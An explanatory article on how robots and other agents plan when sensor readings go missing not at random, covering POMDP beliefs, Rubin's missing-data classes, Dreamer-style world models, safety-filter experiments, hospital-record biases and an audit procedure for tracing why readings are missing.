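# Planning on imputed state when observations are not missing at random

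## Hidden state, missing readings and planning

Planning on imputed state means choosing actions using estimates of things an agent did not observe. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that recommends treatment in an intensive care unit. When a sensor drops out, a camera fogs over or a nurse skips a measurement on a busy night, the planner still needs a value for the missing reading. Part of the system estimates it, usually based on what it learned from the readings that did arrive. If readings go missing more often when conditions are dangerous, those that arrive make conditions look safer than they are, and the agent plans for the safer conditions.

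Two theories are relevant to this problem, and they have developed largely separately. Operations research and AI have a theory of decisions under partial observation, framed in terms of states, beliefs and policies, while statistics has had a theory of missing data since the 1970s. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) aim to join the two in *Missingness-MDPs*, and say that earlier work on planning typically neglected the distinctions statisticians draw between kinds of missing data.

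### Acting on a partly seen state

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent sees it. For a robot that carries linen around a hospital, the state includes its position, its battery charge and whether the lift is working. An *observation* is what the sensors return at a given moment, which may be part of the state, a distorted version of it, or nothing. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

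When the agent always sees the whole state, the standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that gives the expected reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past, and its policy can pair each state with an action.

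A partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*, adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after the agent has acted and reached a new state. The agent now sees only the observation and has to infer the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot in an office building. To the robot, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. If it responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It does better by keeping a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it could be in, given its past observations and actions.

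A small example of theirs shows how a belief changes. Four squares lie in a row, numbered from west to east, and square 3 is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look alike. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At the start, the robot gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third. After it moves east, the probabilities of squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 9, 10 and 9 in 30. The robot does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest to sum to one gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is most likely at the east end.

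The general recipe is Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new belief, a the action, o the observation, T the transition function and O the observation function. The sum uses the old belief and the action to give the probability of each next state. The factor O then weights each state by how probable the observation is there. A belief computed this way contains all the past information useful to the agent, so a longer memory would not improve its choices.

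Kaelbling and colleagues think that acting on only the most probable state, which would be simpler, is plausible in some cases but inadequate in general. A lost robot may do best to read a sign or ask for directions, but it has a reason to do so only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. The POMDP needs no special category for such actions, because every action both changes the world and brings information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward and learns from the crash that it was in a dead end. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) lists successful applications in navigation, search and tracking, autonomous driving and manipulation, among others.

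All this assumes that the agent has a complete and correct model of how the world works. Nobody has such a model for a robot with a camera in a real building, so the robot has to learn one. A *world model* is a learned model that estimates the present state from past observations and predicts how actions change it. Generating plausible video is not enough to qualify. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, defines a world model as one that takes the current state or observation together with an action and predicts what comes next. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allows the predictions to be of pixels, objects, physical variables or just rewards.

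Many world models compress the history into an internal vector, the *latent state*, and predict from it. Wang and colleagues write this compression as s = f(h), where h is the history, and call s a belief state, though the formula doesn't require s to be a probability distribution. The vector may contain only a single best guess, with no information about how uncertain that guess is.

*Imputation* means replacing a missing value with an estimate. A robot that loses its range reading can carry the last one forward, use the long-run average, or predict the value from its other sensors. Each method yields one number, and a planner that receives only that number will treat it like a measurement. *Multiple imputation* instead draws several values from a distribution, runs the analysis once for each draw and pools the results, so the spread among the draws shows the uncertainty.

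### Why a reading is missing

How far anyone can trust an imputed value depends on why the real one is missing. The *missingness process* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that decides which parts of the state are recorded at each step. The standard classification of these processes comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data. Before then, according to Mohan and Pearl (2018) in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, the popular practice was to assume that values went missing totally at random. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the 1976 paper did not use the current term "missing completely at random", and that Rubin instead described data as both missing at random and "observed at random".

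Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the state. Wendland and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that sits loosely on a patient. If it slips off as often in fever as in health, the lost temperatures are a random subset of all the temperatures, so the remaining readings are still representative.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends only on observed values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, use the example of blood pressure in routine health records, which doctors measure more often in older patients and in those with cardiovascular disease. In their simulated data, blood pressure is missing with probability 0.8 for young patients without the disease and 0.1 for elderly patients with it.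 The missing pressures are therefore lower on average than the recorded ones. But among patients of the same age group and disease status, missing and recorded pressures have the same distribution, so an analyst who knows both variables for each patient can fill the gaps within each group without bias.

The term "missing at random" is unfortunate, and Mohan and Pearl cite several statisticians who call it a misnomer. Researchers see a pattern in their missing values, conclude that the values are not missing "at random", and give up on methods that would have worked.

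Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on unobserved values, even after accounting for the observed ones. Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example is body mass index. A doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh the patient and record the result. Of two patients with otherwise identical records, the heavier one is therefore more likely to have an index on file. The missing values tend to be lower than the recorded ones, and no grouping by the recorded variables will remove the difference.

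In that example the value affects its own chance of being missing, which is called *self-censoring*. Wendland and colleagues give a numerical example in which a feature is missing half the time when it has one value and nine times in ten when it has the other. MNAR data need not be self-censoring. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes a weighing scale that wears out without anyone noticing and fails to record more readings over time, while the heavier objects happen to be weighed later. Weight has no effect on the scale, but readings for heavy objects are still missing more often, and the remaining measurements are distorted.

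Whether data are MAR or MNAR also depends on what the record contains. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's paper, which is written as a dialogue, the researcher worries that men see the doctor less often and tend to have higher blood pressure. The data may still be MAR if the record includes each patient's sex, because the analyst can group by it, but they are MNAR if it doesn't. Bhaskaran and Smeeth hold that nobody can test for MAR from the data, since the comparison would require the missing values. Mohan and Pearl, however, derive some consequences of their version of MAR that data can contradict.

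Missingness is *ignorable* when an analyst can leave it out of the model without biasing the quantity of interest. Seaman and colleagues explain that this holds when a model of the data alone leads to the same inferences as a joint model of the data and the missingness process. For likelihood-based and Bayesian analysis, Rubin required the data to be MAR and the parameters of the missingness process to be "distinct" from those of the data. Roughly, this means that learning how often the thermometer slips would reveal nothing further about how temperatures behave. For inferences that rest on how an estimate would vary from sample to sample, he also required the data to be observed at random.

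Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners misread "ignorable" as "harmless". The blood pressures above can be ignorably missing, yet an analyst who dropped the incomplete records and averaged the rest would get too high a figure. When missingness is ignorable, the analyst does not have to model why values are missing but must still use the remaining values carefully. Under MNAR, the analyst generally has to account for the missingness as well, for instance with a selection model or a pattern-mixture model. Rubin urged practising statisticians to consider the process that causes missing data far more often than they did, but according to Mohan and Pearl, the field fell into a habit of assuming MAR.

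*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) describes two problems that a missing reading causes for an agent that learns while it acts. The agent must choose an action now, although the best action may depend on the part of the state it cannot see. Later it must learn from the experience, and it is unclear how to credit an action to a state that was only partly recorded. The agent does know its own actions, because it chose them. In a sequence of decisions, unlike in a one-off survey, earlier states, actions and rewards can also influence what goes missing now. For example, a robot that knocked its sensor against a door frame ten steps ago may still be losing readings.

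### A robot at a passage

In an invented example of this difficulty, a robot comes to the same passage 1,000 times. The passage is blocked on 100 visits and clear on 900. A sensor checks the passage, and its readings are always correct, but sometimes it gives none. Steam both blocks the passage and prevents the sensor from giving a reading, so readings are missing much more often when the passage is blocked.

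| | Sensor reports | Sensor is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way blocked | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Way clear | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The state in this example is either "blocked" or "clear", and the robot records only a report of "blocked", a report of "clear", or silence. The chance of silence is 70% when the way is blocked and 10% when it is clear. Because this chance depends on the value that the silence hides, the data are MNAR. They are also self-censoring by Wendland and colleagues' definition, even though steam causes the missing readings.

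The robot can proceed or wait, with these payoffs:

| | Way clear | Way blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −50 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot can also switch on a second sensor, which always shows correctly whether the way is clear but reduces the robot's reward by 2. A robot that uses this sensor and acts on the reading gets a total reward of 8 if the way is clear and −2 if it is blocked.

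On the 840 visits with a report, the policy is obvious: proceed when the report is "clear" and wait when it is "blocked". The other 160 visits are harder. The table splits them into 70 and 90, but the robot's log shows only 160 blanks, alongside 30 reports of "blocked" and 810 of "clear". Whoever builds the robot's world model has only that log to learn from. When the sensor gives no report, what probability should the robot assign to the way ahead being blocked, and should it proceed, wait or use the second sensor?

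## Find out what a world model fills in and what it leaves out

When the sensor at the passage gives no reading, the robot's software still has to produce a probability that the way is blocked. If the robot has a learned world model, that probability usually comes from the model's prediction. Anyone auditing the robot needs to know what the model substitutes for a missing reading and whether its latent state contains the quantities that safety depends on.

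### From observations to a latent state

Dreamer is a family of learning agents that train a world model on recorded experience and then train a policy on sequences that the model generates. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, set out the parts of its third version, DreamerV3. The latent state consists of a recurrent memory h, which summarises the past, and a second vector z, which describes the present situation. Each time step t runs as follows:

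1. The model updates its memory from the previous latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. From the memory alone, it predicts a distribution over the present situation, p(zₜ | hₜ). This is the *prior*.
3. When the observation xₜ arrives, another network combines it with the memory to give a corrected distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This is the *posterior*.
4. The model draws zₜ from the posterior, and the policy chooses an action from hₜ and zₜ.

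The robot in the row of four squares alternated prediction and correction in the same way, but it was given the probability of every move and observation. Dreamer has to learn these probabilities, and its policy receives one sample of z rather than the whole distribution.

Leaving aside the terms for rewards and episode endings, and some weights, the training loss at each step is

−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

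The first term is large when the model cannot reconstruct the observation from its latent state. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, so the second term is large when the observation was unexpected. Reducing this term trains the model to predict z before the observation arrives. Dreamer needs that ability because it trains its policy on imagined sequences, which have no observations.

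### What takes the place of a missing reading

If xₜ never arrives, the model cannot compute the posterior, but it still has the prior. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the posterior where there is a reading and the prior where there is none, so the model's prediction serves as the imputation.

A world model can fill in missing observations well. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested a team of agents with several kinds of sensor input, including sound. When the sound dropped out, the recurrent model carried its last estimate forward, and its success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. A simpler model, which joined its inputs into one vector and received zeros in place of the missing sound, succeeded 30.9% of the time.

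Replacing a failed reading with zeros is also imputation, even if nobody intended it as such. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) studies camera failures in which a robot's control model receives either an all-black image or repeated copies of the last image before the fault. If that last image shows a clear corridor, the model will keep receiving it even after someone parks a trolley there. An auditor should therefore check the code for the value that enters the network when a reading fails, and for any flag that marks it as a substitute.

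Some agents also discard readings that did arrive. Zollicoffer and colleagues use the KL term to measure surprise, and their agent ignores sensors whose readings are too surprising. With only one sensor, the agent rejects any image that the model reconstructs badly and acts on the model's prediction instead. In simulated driving with up to five failed sensors, this selection kept rewards high as failures accumulated. However, the experimenters chose the failures and always left at least one sensor intact. On a real road, an obstacle that the model did not predict would also be surprising. The filter could then discard the readings that matter most, creating missingness that depends on the value.

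What the model predicts in a gap depends on what it learned from. Write mₜ for whether the reading at time t was recorded. A full account of the robot's log would multiply three factors at each step:

p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · p(xₜ | sₜ) · p(mₜ | sₜ, xₜ)

The three terms describe how the state changes, what the sensor would read, and whether the log contains the reading. Dreamer's loss has counterparts of the first two but not the third. At a step without a reading, there is nothing to reconstruct, and the posterior is the prior, so the divergence between them is zero. The step therefore adds nothing to the loss, and the model can learn about it only from later readings.

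Training this way implicitly assumes that the missingness is ignorable. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) gives the key condition for models with a hidden state: whether a value is missing must be independent of both the missing values and the latent states. Steam at the passage violates this condition.

The log holds 840 reports, of which 30 are "blocked", so a model trained on them predicts a blocked passage with probability 30/840, or 3.6%. A log ten times as long would give the same figure. During a silence, no observation arrives to correct it. The robot proceeds because the expected reward is 0.964 × 10 − 0.036 × 50, or about 7.9, which beats both waiting (0) and using the second sensor (7.6). But the way is blocked on 70 of the 160 silent visits, and proceeding on those 160 visits earns an average of −16.25. The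 model's prediction is accurate for the visits that produced reports, but the robot relies on it during the silent ones.

### Readings that arrive late

A delayed reading is missing when the agent has to act but available when an engineer trains the model. Karamzade and colleagues study random delays, where several readings or none can arrive in one step, and a newer reading can arrive before an older one. Their agent stores its latent state from the last step up to which it has every reading, along with any later readings that have already arrived. When a late reading arrives, the agent recomputes forward from the stored state, using the posterior at each step for which it has a reading and the prior at the others.

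When a reading arrives late, the agent has to go back to its other readings, because its belief can lose information that the late reading would make useful. Suppose the agent needs to know whether the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips is odd or even. With one flip missing, its belief is 50:50 whatever the other flips were. When the missing flip arrives, the agent can't work out the answer from that flip and "50:50", so it needs the other flips again.

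Karamzade and colleagues tried this on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images and 50-step episodes. With delays of about 20 steps, their version of Dreamer succeeded in 91% of episodes when the task was to press a button and 100% when it was to reach a target. An agent that treated the newest available image as current succeeded in 12% and 25%. With delays of at most five steps, that simpler agent did about as well as their Dreamer on three of the four tasks. An agent that stood still until a reading arrived was reliable only at closing a drawer, and only when delays were short.

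Karamzade and colleagues' world model trains on complete sequences, because the system waits at the end of each episode for every outstanding observation. This protects it from the passage robot's error, because even readings that came later in dangerous states would be in the training data. But the agent would not use the delay itself as evidence. If steam slowed the sensor's signal, a missing reading would make steam more likely, yet the agent would fall back on a prior that does not account for this. The paper assumes for simplicity that delays do not depend on the state, and notes that the analysis would need some adjustment if they did. The lesson for a builder is to recover late readings from the device before training on its log.

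### Experiments that vary which readings arrive

*MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few experiments focus on lost readings. Researchers who test world models mostly drop readings at random. *La-JEPA* (2026) trains compact robot policies with a latent world model and hides camera images during training. When images from either camera could be hidden, rather than only those from the wrist camera, success rose from 11.4% to 43.8% with shifted camera viewpoints and from 42.0% to 67.1% with sensor noise. This change also nearly doubled how often an image was missing, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from including both cameras and how much from hiding images more often.

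The rate of random loss also matters. In *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, filling each gap with a single estimate worked better than the simpler baselines when up to 40% of values were missing, but performed very badly above that rate. Drawing ten values for each gap worked well even at high rates.

*World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) varies the timing of readings instead. Simulated walking robots have fast and slow sensors, and between readings the model receives the last value again. One version of the model also receives the age of that value, and another receives both the age and the time until the next reading. Anand and colleagues show that the time until the next reading cannot improve a forecast of the state if the future schedule of readings is independent of the future state, given the history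 and the actions. Consistent with this, adding the time until the next reading changed the score by −0.0005, with a margin of 0.0066, on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

They then built a system in which a motor command took effect only when a certain sensor refreshed. Two simulated runs that differed only in the timing of one refresh now drifted apart by 9.14 units of velocity. The model that received the time to the next reading reproduced 7.31 of this difference, and the model without it reproduced 3.02. So the timing of readings can carry a lot of information when it affects the system's behaviour. In this experiment the sensor affected the state, whereas with steam the state affects the sensor. Anand and colleagues say their independence condition excludes sensors whose sampling depends on the state.

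The experiments in which the state determines what goes missing come from forecasting and data generation, where no agent acts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a generator of artificial time series under three such rules: large values go missing more often, one state variable sets the chance of loss, or the chance rises with a summary of all the true values at that moment. The overall share of missing data stays fixed, which separates the effect of the rule from the effect of having less data. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (Sunesh, Ma and Nilol, 2026) models road traffic with a hidden state that also sets the chance of a sensor outage. In tests with simulated outages that depended on the state, the model's half-hour forecasts had 6.34% less error than those of a version that assumed data were missing at random, but training took roughly twice as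 long.

Wendland and colleagues plan with readings that are missing not at random, but their agent already knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the missingness process. A builder with a learned world model would have to combine these designs by hiding the agent's readings with a probability that rises with the hidden danger, and comparing the results with random hiding at the same overall rate.

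### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

A sensor can work perfectly and still give no information about a variable that matters. In classical control, an engineer lists the state variables, so the system can at least represent its uncertainty about one it does not measure. A world model learns its latent state from observations, so it may not represent a quantity that never shows in them. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) test the consequences on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* and distinguish two failures. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not reveal whether the system is violating a safety limit now. In a *prediction gap*, the failure is visible once it happens, but the model cannot foresee it from the observations.

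Their test of an estimation gap uses a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C, and the arm can keep it from overheating by lifting the pan. The ordinary policy leaves the pan where it is. A safety filter, trained inside a Dreamer-type model, estimates how far from failure each action would leave the system and takes control when that distance gets too small. The training data are 180 lifts that a person controlled remotely, recorded with a colour camera and a thermal camera. The "safe" and "unsafe" labels come from the thermal images.

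Kim and colleagues measured how much the images reveal about the safety label, as a fraction of the most they could reveal. Colour images scored 0.221 and thermal images 0.801. They then ran each of three filters 20 times:

| Images in operation | Images the model had to reconstruct in training | Safety information in the input | Pan lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 0.221 | 15% |
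| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 0.853 | 100% |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 0.15 | 100% |

With 20 trials, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 4% to 39% for the colour-only filter and from 80% to 100% for the other two. The difference is still clear because the colour-only interval lies well below the others.

The colour-only model was too pessimistic. When Kim and colleagues had it predict the results of recorded actions, 15% of all its predictions were false alarms, against 0.4% for the model with thermal input. In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan. Its filter often took control early enough but then left the pan on the hotplate. A filter has no basis for choosing to lift the pan if the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as leaving it there, so even a pessimistic model can produce unsafe behaviour.

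The third filter shows that an extra sensor can help even when it is used only during training. In operation, this filter received the same colour images as the first, which still revealed almost nothing about the temperature, and it took control at widely scattered temperatures. But it lifted the pan every time. The model apparently learned from reconstructing thermal images that lifting cools the wax, even though it could not infer the wax's temperature. Kim and colleagues could not establish whether the gain came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how that state changes.

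In the test of a prediction gap, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains count as a failure. Colour images show a spill almost perfectly once it has happened, with a score of 0.962, but they do not show whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the gripper helps detect that. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no safety filter, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

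Kim and colleagues responded by changing the threshold at which the controller blocks a pour. They set it using *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past errors to limit the rate of future ones, and aimed to let through at most 12% of spill-causing motions. For each of the 50 spills, they took the highest spill probability that the model had predicted for the motion responsible. With 50 cases and a 12% target, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of these values, and the controller carries out a motion only if its predicted spill probability is below that. If a new spill-causing motion is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51, its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 6 in 51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

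In new trials with full bottles, both controllers spilled 14% of the time, close to the target. With empty bottles, which are safe to tip, the controller with touch poured in 60% of trials and the colour-only controller in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only controller about as safe as the one with touch by preventing most of its harmless pours. The guarantee holds only while new spills resemble the 50 used to set the threshold, and a builder has to collect that many spills first.

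This study does not show what happens when dangerous conditions cause readings to go missing. In operation, the colour-only robot never records the wax's temperature or the bottle's contents. The temperature is missing whether the wax is cool or hot, so its absence does not depend on its value. The sensor at the passage, by contrast, reports less often when the way is blocked, so the model learns the wrong estimate of how often the way is blocked. Kim and colleagues also had complete thermal images for training. A thermal camera that fogged over as the wax heated would have tested the problem at the passage.

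A simulation in the paper's appendix comes somewhat closer. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows burn damage only after the vehicle leaves. The safety policy trained on colour images learned to stop inside the zone, where no damage ever appeared, and the vehicle overheated. With thermal images, it learned to drive out. The damage is hidden only in some places, and the agent's actions determine whether the vehicle is in one of them. But the colour image shows the vehicle's position, so this is still not a case where a value determines whether it is itself observed.

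### Extra information during training

Engineers call information *privileged* when the agent has it in training but not in operation, like the thermal images for the third wax filter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base a training method, *PIGDreamer*, on such information. In a simulator, they train one world model on the camera images that the robot will have and another on the simulator's true state. They train the camera model's latent state to match one computed from both the images and the true state, and they also give the privileged information to the networks that predict rewards, costs and long-term value. In operation, the robot runs only the camera model and the policy.

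On simulated tasks with safety limits, PIGDreamer kept safety costs close to zero and earned more reward than SafeDreamer, its counterpart without privileged information, but took 28% longer to train. Most of the gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues stopped matching the latent states. Training a policy on the true state and having a camera-based policy copy it worked badly, because the camera-based policy lacked information that the original relied on. Privileged information did not help on some tasks.

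Huang and colleagues use a theorem to argue that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. The theorem compares the value of planning on a belief with an average of the values an agent could achieve if it knew the true state when choosing its actions. It relates two idealised problems and does not measure how far any trained agent underestimates risk.

A latent state can also lose information that the sensors did supply. Training on images rewards a model for predicting how things will look, but two futures can look alike and end differently. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, describe a push that leaves the visible scene unchanged but determines whether a hidden object will later be within reach. They added a training term that separates the latent states of such futures, using the simulator's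 true state to identify the outcomes. Their model succeeded 74.6% of the time on a pushing task with hidden objects, compared with 65.1% for the best competing model, and 78.9% of the time in a maze of similar-looking corridors, compared with 67.3%.

Privileged training can thus teach a model how a hidden quantity responds to actions, but it cannot supply the quantity's current value if the model's inputs in operation contain no information about it, as the score of 0.15 for the third wax filter illustrates.

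### Two checks to run

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires a good model to recover all information about the state from its observations. Few builders can test for this, but Kim and colleagues' diagnostics test whether the model recovers the information that concerns safety. Both diagnostics need runs that the world model did not train on, with a trustworthy safety label at each moment.

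To look for an estimation gap:

1. Divide the runs into three parts, for fitting, calibration and testing. Kim and colleagues used 80%, 10% and 10%.
2. Leave the model's encoder unchanged and fit a simple linear classifier that predicts the label from the encoder's output. Use the calibration part to bring its stated probabilities into line with how often it is right.
3. On the test part, compute the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Call this C. Compute the same average for a forecaster who knows only how common each label is, and call it H.
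4. The score is 1 − C/H. It is 0 if the input adds nothing to the base rate and 1 if it settles the matter.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for this score. The classifier on colour images of the wax was right 87% of the time, mostly because safe moments were common. With safe and unsafe moments weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more information. It also covers only single observations, so a model with a memory may do better.

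One way to look for a prediction gap is to give the model a few steps of a recorded run, then feed it the recorded actions without further observations and compare its predictions of safety with what happened. Kim and colleagues used three steps of history and ran the model to step 16. Overall accuracy can hide differences between models, so it helps to count false reports of safety separately. On the rice task, the colour-only model and the model with touch were both right about 98% of the time, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right in 75% of cases. If there is no second model to compare with, runs that ended in failure can serve as the test.

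The source of the labels can change the result. With a correct label for all 1,000 visits to the passage, the sensor's output, counting a missing report as an output, scores 0.66. On the 840 visits with a report, it scores a perfect 1. An auditor who took the labels from the robot's log would have them only for those 840 visits and would conclude that there was no gap. The labels have to come from another instrument that works even when the passage is full of steam.

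## Trace why an agent's readings go missing

At the passage, the robot's log shows the same blank for every silence. A blank that steam caused is evidence that the way is blocked, while one from a loose cable is not evidence of anything. To tell such gaps apart, an auditor has to ask who or what kept the value out of the log, and on what basis:

1. Follow a reading from the world to the log and list the points where it can drop out. Perhaps nobody takes the measurement, the sensor fails, the message never arrives, or software discards it.
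2. At each point, name the person, program or physical cause that determines whether the reading gets through.
3. Write down what influences that outcome. For a person, this is everything they could see. For a program, it is the program's inputs, and for a physical cause, the conditions that bring it about.
4. Cross out whatever the log also contains. If nothing on the original list had any connection with the state, the gap is MCAR. If the connected items are all in the log, it is MAR. If one of them is not, the auditor should treat the gap as MNAR.

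The connection in step 4 need not be causal. The worn-out weighing scale lost more readings of heavy objects only because they were weighed later, when the scale was more worn. Readings of one variable can also go missing for several reasons, so the log should store a reason code with each blank wherever the system can supply one.

### Hazards and obstructions

On 17 September 2024, a remotely operated arm was about to pick up a fragment of melted fuel inside a wrecked reactor at Fukushima Daiichi when two of its four cameras failed, and the operators suspended the mission (ABC News, *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*). According to *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) by TEPCO, the plant's owner, a probable cause was high radiation, which may have left the cameras without enough voltage to run. TEPCO moved the arm to an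 enclosure with less radiation, left the power on for several days and later tried a higher voltage. None of this worked, so it replaced the cameras and restarted the retrieval in late October.

If radiation was the cause, the cameras were most likely to fail where it was strongest, and a model trained on the surviving pictures would learn mainly from the milder places. But if the outages depend only on the radiation dose, and a separate instrument records the dose throughout, the gaps are MAR. A cheap, robust sensor for the hazard can therefore make the gaps in another sensor's readings MAR.

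Occlusion needs more care, because it matters what blocks the view. Suppose a parked van hides part of a pavement from a driverless car. The hidden stretch is MAR given the van's recorded position if people are as likely to stand behind vans as elsewhere, but not if they tend to step out from behind vans. A pallet so close to the lens that it fills the picture is a case of self-censoring, because the pallet itself prevents the camera from showing where it is.

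### Tests that a doctor orders

Hospital staff usually take more readings when a patient is in danger. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and asked how well 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients with a white blood cell count on file had odds of death 1.45 times those of other patients of the same age, sex and race.

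The hour of the test also predicted survival. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than the rates for patients with an abnormally low count (93.0%) or high count (91.4%) at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Agniel and colleagues identified 174 tests where either the timing or the result improved on age, sex and race as a predictor of survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

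A model that learns from recorded results and fills in the rest will therefore tend to make untested patients look too ill, whereas the passage robot's model makes silent visits look too safe. The direction of the bias varies between tests even within one hospital. Ordering a test was associated with lower survival for 211 of the 233 tests, and with higher survival for the other 22, such as the cholesterol tests typical of a routine check-up. An auditor has to work out the direction for each variable separately.

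Dropping sparse records makes the problem worse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those in class 4 of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1. A rule that keeps only well-documented patients therefore over-represents sicker patients. Such rules are still common. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) excluded patients with a quarter or less of their values on record. Of the remaining patients' values, 43.1% were observed and the rest were filled in by an imputation model.

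Lübberstedt and colleagues checked for one effect of doctors' suspicions. A test shortly before a diagnosis may be part of making that diagnosis, so a model could seem to predict a disease that a doctor already suspected. When they excluded complications recorded within 90 days of the last test, the predictions got somewhat worse for most of the eight groups of complications but stayed better than chance for all of them.

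The reasons for testing can also change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for routine checks. A tick that used to indicate concern about a patient would then show only that the nurse had followed the rule. An auditor has to repeat the classification after any such change.

### When the agent chooses whether to look

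A value can be missing because the agent chose not to measure it. In *active feature acquisition*, the agent decides which measurements to take before it makes a prediction. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient with chest pain. A doctor orders a $100 blood test, reads the result, and then decides whether to order an invasive scan of the heart's arteries, which may reveal more but can also cause bleeding.

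The gaps are missing at random (MAR) if two separate assumptions hold. *No direct effect* means that taking a measurement does not change the underlying values. *No unobserved confounding* means that, given the recorded measurements and past decisions, the decision to measure does not depend on anything hidden about the patient.

An agent's own choices usually satisfy the second assumption, because the agent can act only on what it has received. Suppose the robot switches on its second sensor whenever the first is silent and the battery is above half charge. The second sensor's gaps will be highly selective, but an auditor with the log can reproduce every decision. The gaps are therefore MAR given the logged history, even if the robot uses the sensor mostly when it predicts trouble.

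Logs of human work may omit something the person acted on. The doctor may have ordered the scan because the patient was grey and sweating, without writing that down. Two patients with identical records then differ in a way that affected who got the scan, so the missing scans are MNAR. The same applies to a robot that learns from a person's remote control, if that person could see the room directly and the log holds only the robot's camera images. An engineer who treats human logs as if an agent had produced them will assume MAR where it does not hold.

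The agent's advantage depends on good logging. If the robot acts on full images but the log keeps only a summary of them, the auditor is in the same position as someone reading the doctor's notes. The log also needs to cover the relevant situations. If the robot never uses its second sensor when its battery is low, there are no readings to learn from about what that sensor would have shown.

Some measurements change the value they measure. A robot that pushes a door to find out whether it is locked may open it, and the auditor then cannot learn from the reading what the state would have been without the push. von Kleist and colleagues show that if both assumptions fail, recorded data cannot in general determine how well a new acquisition policy would perform. If only the second fails, the case can be more tractable than most MNAR problems, because in their model a decision to measure may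 depend on hidden past values but not on the value it would reveal.

### Withheld values and failing systems

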